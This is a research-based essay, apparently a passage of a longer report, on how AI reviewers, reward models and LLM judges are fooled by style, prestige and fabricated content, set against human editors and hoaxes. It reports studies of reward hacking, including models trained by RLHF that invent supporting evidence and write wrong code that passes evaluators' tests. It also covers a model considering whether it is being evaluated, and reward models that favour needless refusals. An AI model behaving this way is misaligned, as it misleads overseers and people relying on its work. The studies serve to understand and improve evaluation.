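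How far the score should fall depends on the error. A typo should barely lower it, while a conclusion that contradicts the results should usually lead to rejection. Zubeldia and colleagues' severity levels would be a good basis for testing this, but they were graded separately for each type of error, so a blatant citation error may matter less to a paper than a subtle mistake in its main proof.

Jiang and colleagues recommend a rule that if a reviewer flags a paper for integrity, the paper cannot be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. With o3 as the reviewer, this rule would send nearly half of all honest papers to senior reviewers, who are already short of time. It would be more practical for errors that a person or program can quickly confirm, such as a result that differs between the abstract and a table. Even then, someone has to act on the finding. In the AAAI survey,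 only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

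## Do reward models and pairwise judges score style above substance?

A conference can overrule an AI-written review, but RLHF uses a reward model's scores directly to train another model. The best-documented errors in those scores involve length and formatting, and they result from how reward models learn.

### How length comes to earn points

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. It also works in reverse. If people choose answer A over answer B with probability p, the gap d that fits their choices is:

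d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose people chose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and a reward model can detect only which answer is longer. Training will make the model score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The model will then rank the longer answer first every time, even though people chose the shorter one in 40% of pairs.

The 60% figure is realistic. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets.

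A real reward model can also detect some substance. If people chose long answers only because those were more often correct, a model that could detect correctness wouldn't need to use length. When correctness is hard to detect, length is an easily measured substitute. Suppose the model can detect correctness only partly, and scores a correct answer 0.3 points above a wrong one of the same length. If someone pads the wrong answer, the length bonus of 0.41 puts it ahead by 0.11. On an easier question, where correctness is worth 2 points, the same bonus doesn't change the order.

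Other features can earn points in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training collection. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the rate was 54.4%. By the formula, these rates correspond to gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

They then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Three LLM judges and four reward models trained on that collection compared the rewritten answers with the originals. Three people also voted on 100 pairs for each feature. The models picked the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%.

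The preference for lists may not be a fault, since the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Their preference for vague answers is more worrying. On those pairs they disagreed with people slightly more than half the time, which is worse than chance. One vague answer about the benefits of exercise was close to hollow text: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The more specific answer said that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes.

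Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled the worse one. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%.

### Five judges and Markdown

An LLM judge that picks the better of two answers may have the same bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges, all released in 2025 or earlier, on pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair was plain prose and the other used Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict.

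Soumik and a volunteer chose between the answers in 30 of these pairs to see whether people prefer the same answers as the judges. The table also includes a separate length test, in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The figure for that test is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Chose Markdown | Preference for length |
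|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −0.04 |
| Two people | 57% | not tested |

The human figure is a rough estimate. One person chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Still, the human rate is at most 70% within Soumik's margin of error, far below the rates for the two Gemini models. The result for Llama is less certain because, with 30 pairs, its true rate could be as low as 56%.

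The judges' preference for Markdown may be partly reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose it for mathematics, where numbered steps help a reader. In creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Soumik did not break down the human choices by subject, so we don't know whether people's preferences also vary this way.

When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. Three of them also rewarded padding, so the preference for length was not simply a failure to recognise good answers.

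#### Do the remedies work?

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict was the most useful remedy for formatting bias. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing Markdown. But it also made GPT-4o favour longer answers, moving its length score from −0.04 to +0.26.

Another common remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This barely affected formatting bias, which is unsurprising because the Markdown answer has the same bullet points in either position.

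Soumik's combined method used reasoning, a marking scheme and reversed order. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human verdicts, it raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Although Claude agreed with people more often overall, its formatting bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

The combined method also failed on LLMBar, a harder benchmark from 2023. It contains 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and many of the worse answers have some superficial appeal. On 200 of these pairs, the combined method lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Reversing the order probably caused much of the drop, because it can produce ties, which are always wrong on LLMBar. Ties were often correct in the MT-Bench sample, where they made up about a quarter of the human verdicts. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised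 Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

### Benchmarks that set style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind for reward models. One of its examples is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a third answer, which repeated the error and added a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics".

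RM-Bench has 1,327 requests about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Both answers come in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown. This resembles the four-version design, with three styles in place of two. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the fancier style.
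- **Normal:** the styles match.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the fancier style.

The model with the best overall score in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Guessing would get 50%. On Hard math comparisons it got only 28.4%, so it usually preferred the wrong answer written in a fancier style.

Some other models did better on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B got 69.4%, but only 57.5% on Easy, so it seems to have tended to score plain answers higher. That is also a style bias, and a test with only the Hard comparisons would have made it look like good judgement.

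Current models do much better. The table shows selected results from a comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Their own system gives a judge criteria and checking tools to consult before it decides.

| Grader | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B as an ordinary judge | 89.8 | 81.1 |
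| GPT-4o as an ordinary judge | 73.1 | 64.9 |

The overall RM-Bench score is the average of Easy, Normal and Hard. A model with an average of 92.8% must have scored at least 78% on Hard, even with perfect scores on the other two. The newer Skywork model is about the same size as the 2024 one, so size does not explain the improvement, but better training data probably does. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million.

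The claim that reward models do worse than chance when style favors the wrong answer is therefore out of date for the best models. But RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, and it has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to correct those two biases. A model could score well on it and still reward vague answers or invented statistics. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026).

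An older and more general benchmark, RewardBench, is already close to saturation, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), asks a model to find the one correct answer among four in most of its sections, so guessing gets 25%. One section, Focus, follows LLMBar's method, with wrong answers that respond to a slightly different request. The newer Skywork model got 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Reward models can now usually tell when a fluent answer responds to the wrong request. They are worse at checking details, even though a short program could check for the letter u.

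### Removing a bias without adding judgement

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the style bias from a reward model without collecting new data. They estimated how each of about 74,500 training pairs affected the model's errors on RM-Bench. They then gave more weight to pairs that discouraged reliance on style and less to pairs that encouraged it, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in about 5% of pairs, and retrained the model. The table shows accuracy in two subjects.

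| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, before | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat, after | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| Code, before | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 |
| Code, after | 73.2 | 52.9 | 29.4 |

In chat, the method removed almost all of the net effect of style, as accuracy was about the same on Easy and Hard. But when the styles matched, the model was hardly better than before at recognising a correct answer. Across all subjects, the gain on Hard cancelled the loss on Easy, so average accuracy stayed at about 66%.

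Nothing changed for code. The model could barely tell correct programs from incorrect ones when the styles matched, and it still chose the fancier answer most of the time. If it had ignored style and guessed, it would have scored 50% in all three columns.

The retraining also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons for requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good assistant should answer these requests. Refusals are usually short, so a model that has learned to penalize length may score a needless refusal above a helpful answer. The improvement on RM-Bench is also less impressive because the method used that benchmark as its target. On RewardBench 2, the average fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

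### High scores for gibberish

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested gibberish on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in RewardBench 2's published ranking. They found two sets of gibberish that it gave average scores of +33.64 and +43.78, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers to the same requests.

This gibberish came from a search for text with high scores. Random strings averaged −3.42, so ordinary nonsense would get a low score, and a tester who submitted a hundred fakes written by hand might have missed the problem. The result shows how far a score can diverge from quality under optimisation, but not how often the reward model scores ordinary answers wrongly.

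### Why an error costs more in training

Training is also a search for high scores, held back by the usual penalty for moving too far from the original assistant. If β is the strength of that penalty and training reaches its optimum, an answer that scores d points more than another becomes more likely relative to it by a factor of:

e^(d/β)

Suppose an assistant starts out padding 5% of its answers, padding earns the 0.41 points from the earlier example, and β is 0.1. The factor is then about 60, and the assistant ends up padding about three-quarters of its answers, even though the people who supplied the training data preferred long answers only 60% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a stronger penalty reduces the effect, but a small error in the scores can still change the assistant's behavior substantially.

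Heilig's conjecture about GPT-5's fiction describes the same process, with strange metaphors in place of padding.

There is some direct evidence that a reward model's biases carry over to the assistant trained with it. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models, a very small sample, and found that those that did better on RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons produced assistants that depended less on style. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score is not enough to predict how well it will work in training. An assistant could turn out much worse if its reward model was built from a different model family than its own.

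#### Becoming convincing without becoming correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training can also mislead people. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which.

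For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on human judgements, either of similar arguments or of general chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest available tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

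After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, depending on the task and the reward, but the share of correct answers barely increased. With the reward based on similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

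In effect, training had produced hoax submissions that nobody intended. McAuley and Stewart worked out what Harris would admire and wrote it, whereas training repeatedly adjusted these models towards a higher score until they produced what evaluators would accept.

The conditions made the evaluators easier to mislead. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now very old, and the programming reward was unusually easy to satisfy without solving the problem. More time or fuller tests would probably have reduced the effect. But developers also use hurried human judgements, because careful ones are expensive.

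Later research has tried to make reward models harder to exploit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) treat the assistant in training as an adversary that will find any weakness in its reward model. They trained reward models on several kinds of manipulated text, and assistants trained with these reward models did less reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the developers wanted). Training against one kind of manipulation often gave little protection against others, so a developer who has corrected for length and formatting should still expect the assistant to find other weaknesses to exploit.

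## How do AI graders' failures differ from human editors'?

Reward models learn to favour polish from human choices, so we should expect people to favour it too. In a famous 1970 test, three researchers hired an actor and gave him a meaningless lecture to learn the day before. According to Open Culture's *The Dr. Fox Lecture* (2011), they presented him at a conference near Lake Tahoe as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His subject was "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education".

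Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published their results in 1973. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists three audiences of 11, 11 and 33 people, mostly educators and mental health professionals. All three rated the lecture highly. The researchers concluded that student satisfaction may be little more than "the illusion of having learned", as quoted in Education Week (2014). But no audience heard the same actor give a real lecture, so the results don't show how much the missing content lowered his ratings.

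*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) reports a replication that showed the original video to several groups of students. The researchers checked whether the students were agreeing with whatever the questionnaire suggested, whether they knew too little about the subject to judge, and whether the speaker's supposed eminence had swayed them. Every group gave high ratings. The students said they had enjoyed the lecture, but when the researchers asked them directly about learning, they did not believe they had learned anything.

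The students' two answers are consistent, because a lecture can be both enjoyable and empty. It is harder to excuse o3's passing scores for papers it had flagged as possibly fabricated, because an acceptance score should account for fabrication.

Some AI graders give more weight to presentation than people do. Two Gemini models chose the Markdown version of an answer far more often than two human judges did, and one reward model scored some gibberish above GPT-5's answers. An editor seems very unlikely to make the second mistake. But finding that gibberish took an automated search, which nobody can run on an editor, so people may also have strange weaknesses that no test has exposed.

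### Names and institutions

Harris read Malley's poems alongside a letter about the poet's death, and Sokal's editors were interested in his article because he was a physicist. Academic referees also respond to information about the author. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

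Howell and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They took ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and replaced the real authors with 40 invented names in turn. They paired each name with Harvard, Stanford, and two much less prestigious public universities, one in Massachusetts and one in California. The model acted as editor and as reviewer, and judged every combination 50 times.

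The less prestigious affiliations lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, which is at most one point on a scale of 1 to 100. They also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, though this was only just statistically significant. The penalty in the editor's scores is more reliable, because it appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and survived a correction for the number of tests. Women also did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

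These effects are small, but the papers had all been good enough for a leading journal. A one-point penalty is more likely to change the decision on a borderline paper.

Howell and colleagues give more prominence to their finding that naming any author at all cut rejection recommendations by about a quarter. But only 500 of the 80,500 recommendations were for anonymous papers, so the difference of 1.7 percentage points amounts to eight or nine recommendations, which could be chance.

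Other models also show a preference for prestige. Howell and colleagues cite an experiment on over 1,000 economics papers, in which language models gave higher ratings to papers under the names of top male authors and elite institutions than to the same papers without names. They also cite an audit of nine models on machine-learning papers, which found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions and smaller gender effects that varied between models.

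Models sometimes favour the less privileged person. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), mostly when their countries had low incomes. Two small open models, from Google and Meta, favoured people from the Global North. The task was not grading, and the models differed in too many ways for the study to show why their preferences differed. One possible reason is that developers train their larger models to avoid discriminating against disadvantaged groups. Howell and colleagues suggest that such training has reduced biases about race and gender but has not addressed institutional prestige.

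Howell and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, hiding the authors' names, should work better for a model, which sees only the text it gets, than for human referees, who often recognise well-known authors anyway. But their own preparations cast doubt on this. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data included earlier drafts or press coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

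None of these studies tested the effect of a story as moving as Ethel's letter. A tester could easily do so by submitting the same poems with and without the letter.

### Do AI reviewers notice the same things?

A hoax that fools one editor may fail with the next, because people notice different things. AI reviewers seem to be more alike. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

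Individually, the AI reviewers did well. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the paper's best human referee. The other two models were about as good as the best referee by this measure.

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted a pair as a match if both criticisms were the same objection to the same part of the paper. The match rate was 21.0% between different AI reviewers and 3.1% between different people. A more detailed breakdown in their study gives 20.9% and 3.4%. They used a language model to identify matches and corrected the figures for its errors.

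These percentages exaggerate the difference. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, because the instructions allowed no more than five, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Two reviews with four criticisms each make 16 pairs, so 21% is just over three matches. Two reviews with nine each make 81 pairs, so 3.1% is two or three matches. If each criticism matches at most one other, about 85% of an AI reviewer's criticisms also appear in the other AI review, compared with about 28% for people, which is a threefold difference rather than a sevenfold one. The instructions also told the AI reviewers to pick the most important problems, and good reviewers are more likely to agree on those. It would have been fairer to compare the AI reviews with each human reviewer's four most important criticisms.

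AI reviewers often raise the same points, which limits what a panel of them can add. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human referee raised. If three AI reviewers had each found 27% independently, they would have found 61% between them (1 − 0.73³), but the three found only 46%. Any group of reviewers would have some of this shortfall, because everyone finds the obvious problems.

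Kim and colleagues did not submit any fakes, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that AI reviewers that flag the same problems also miss the same ones. If so, a fake that passes one AI reviewer has a good chance of passing others. The models may agree because developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Many AI graders also run on the same model, so a school and a conference that both used it would have graders with the same weaknesses.

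A standard formula shows why adding similar graders helps so little. Let ρ be the correlation between any two graders' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always go together. Averaging the scores of n equally reliable graders then reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent graders would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlations in the table are invented, since the overlap in criticisms doesn't tell us the correlation in scores.

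| Graders | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

If AI graders' errors had a correlation of 0.6, a thousand graders would be worth fewer than 1.7 independent ones. Ten people whose errors are only slightly correlated would be far more useful.

However, models do not all miss the same errors. In Litvak's test, the systems together caught many more planted errors than the best one alone. Combining reviewers works better for finding errors than for setting scores, because a panel finds an error if any member does.

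Adding a person to a panel of AI reviewers should help more than adding another model. Only 5.1% of the pairs matched between an AI reviewer and a human reviewer, little more than between two people. A single AI reviewer is likewise a useful addition to a human panel, and 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were new to the human referees' reports.

The variety among human reviewers is hard on honest authors. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review about a tenth of its submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But this variety also means that a hoaxer who gets lucky with one committee can't count on getting past the next.

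People can also lose their independence, as Harris's co-editors probably did with the Malley poems.

#### Lack of time and lack of background

The scientists' comments suggest that people and models also make mistakes for different reasons. People are short of time. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked a paper's equations against its code, and admitted that they don't do this regularly because it takes so long.

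The models had time to process everything, but their reviews often failed to account for what was normal in a field. This was the most common complaint, with 54 comments. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that research groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep this information internal and nobody expects them to publish it.

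Another 37 comments concerned reviews that wrongly listed something as missing from the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, though the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues blame the length of the material. When the files exceed what a model can process at once, the system summarises the earlier parts and may lose details.

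A hoaxer might hide a flaw in different places for human and AI reviewers. A busy referee may never open the code, while a model may read a long supplement and then lose track of its contents.

### Do models supply the missing meaning?

Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, describe a skill that could be a weakness in a grader. They replaced the main words in English passages with invented ones, leaving only punctuation, word endings and function words such as "the" and "with". In one passage, a man "sproles into an ghitch flount with his crurp". A model translated this as moving into an apartment building with his wife. The translation was nearly right, and the model could not have memorized the passage, which came from an unpublished student essay.

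Across 150 passages, GPT-5.1's translations averaged a similarity of 0.59 to the originals, compared with 0.43 to other passages of the same type. Only models that reason before answering did the task well. Lupyan and Yang call the ability clearly superhuman.

One hypothesis is that a grader with this ability might also read meaning into hollow text and give credit for it. One of Lupyan and Yang's examples shows how this could happen. The original passage used labels on medical devices to explain that federal law overrides state law. After they replaced every main word with "BLANK", a model recovered the legal principle but made up a fluent, plausible sentence about warnings on cigarette packages.

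The experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because every passage had a real meaning to recover. The models also had instructions to guess specific words rather than use placeholders like "something". A grader might work out what a muddled essay was meant to say and still mark it down for being muddled.

The evidence from actual grading is mixed. The model that justified the one-word answer "solution" on the student's behalf fits the hypothesis well. But Claude Opus 4.6 did not invent a sensible argument for the nonsensical paper on protein folding.

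People also supply meanings that a text lacks, as Harris did with the word "resinous". Models may do it more because they are much better at it, but a better reader could equally be quicker to notice that the meaning isn't there.

One could test this by asking a grader several times what an essay claims before asking for a mark. If the essay makes a real claim, the answers should agree. If the grader is making up the claim, the answers may differ between runs, though a model might also make up the same common idea every time.

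### Testing a model and testing an editor

Howell and colleagues based their method on studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers invented applications. An employer who kept getting the same CV under different names would notice. GPT-4o-mini kept no memory between requests, so the researchers could collect 402,500 responses about the same ten papers. They needed that many to detect a penalty of 1%. Harris may have had biases of that size, but no experiment could have found them. This is partly why AI graders' faults are better documented than human editors'.

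Test results for a model can also go out of date quickly. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.0 Pro raised 37.7% of the best points from human reviews, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised only 13.9%. A school or conference that tested the older version would know little about the newer one. A developer may change a model in response to a published test, as Heilig suspected OpenAI had done with his nonsense phrases.

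A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In a December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A grader that suspects a hoax may read more critically than it does in ordinary use, so the test would overstate how careful it is. Human editors can be suspicious too, but they usually have no reason to be until the first hoax becomes public knowledge.

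Being caught publishing a fake embarrasses a human editor. In August 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about a case report in the journal *Medicine* of a man whose heart was in his abdomen, with images that had apparently come from a satirical paper. A week later the journal retracted the report and five other papers that shared authors with it. The embarrassment evidently made the journal act, but this doesn't show that its editors will catch the next fake. Embarrassment also didn't change Harris's mind about the Ern Malley poems, which he went on defending after he was exposed, ridiculed and fined.

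A model has no reputation to protect and usually won't remember the hoax in its next conversation. A user can put an example of a fake in the prompt, which helped GPT-4 with pseudo-profound nonsense, but someone has to include it every time. The developer, which does have a reputation to protect, can retrain the model. Retraining corrects every copy of the new version at once, whereas each human editor has to hear about a hoax and take it seriously. But a correction may cover only the fake that prompted it, as the filter for BABEL essays showed.

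### A made-up disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students where language models get their information. Starting in early 2024, her team posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no referee has reviewed). The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) describes what looks like an ordinary clinical trial, with fifty participants and a control group.

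The rest was less convincing. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", the methods section included a statement that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements listed colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots still repeated the claim that bixonimania, an invented disease, was real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which relays a report in *Nature*, says that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare" and Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some of the questions had mentioned bixonimania by name, which made the mistake easier to make. When Osmanovic Thunström described only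 symptoms, the chatbots suggested more common conditions first.

The withdrawal notice for Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, names the invented authors and says that the preprint went online on 6 May 2024. The chatbots gave their April answers before then, so they must have used the blog posts or the other preprint. They may have found these by searching the web, since training a new model on them would normally take longer. The server didn't withdraw the preprint until April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

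People repeated the claim too. A peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited the fake research and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Its authors almost certainly hadn't read the research they cited. According to Osmanovic Thunström, the citation then made the disease look more real to the chatbots.

However, the chatbots were answering questions about a disease, not grading the preprint. A model that repeats a claim from a web page might still reject the paper behind it if given the full text and asked for a review. The scientists who cited the preprint weren't grading it either. The journal's referees were graders, but they were judging the paper that cited the preprint, and referees rarely read every source a paper cites.

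The episode therefore shows that chatbots and scientists both pass on claims without checking them, but it gives little evidence of how well either would judge the fake paper. A tester could find out by asking both to review the full text, first with the jokes and then without them. The tester would need to invent a new disease, because bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page.
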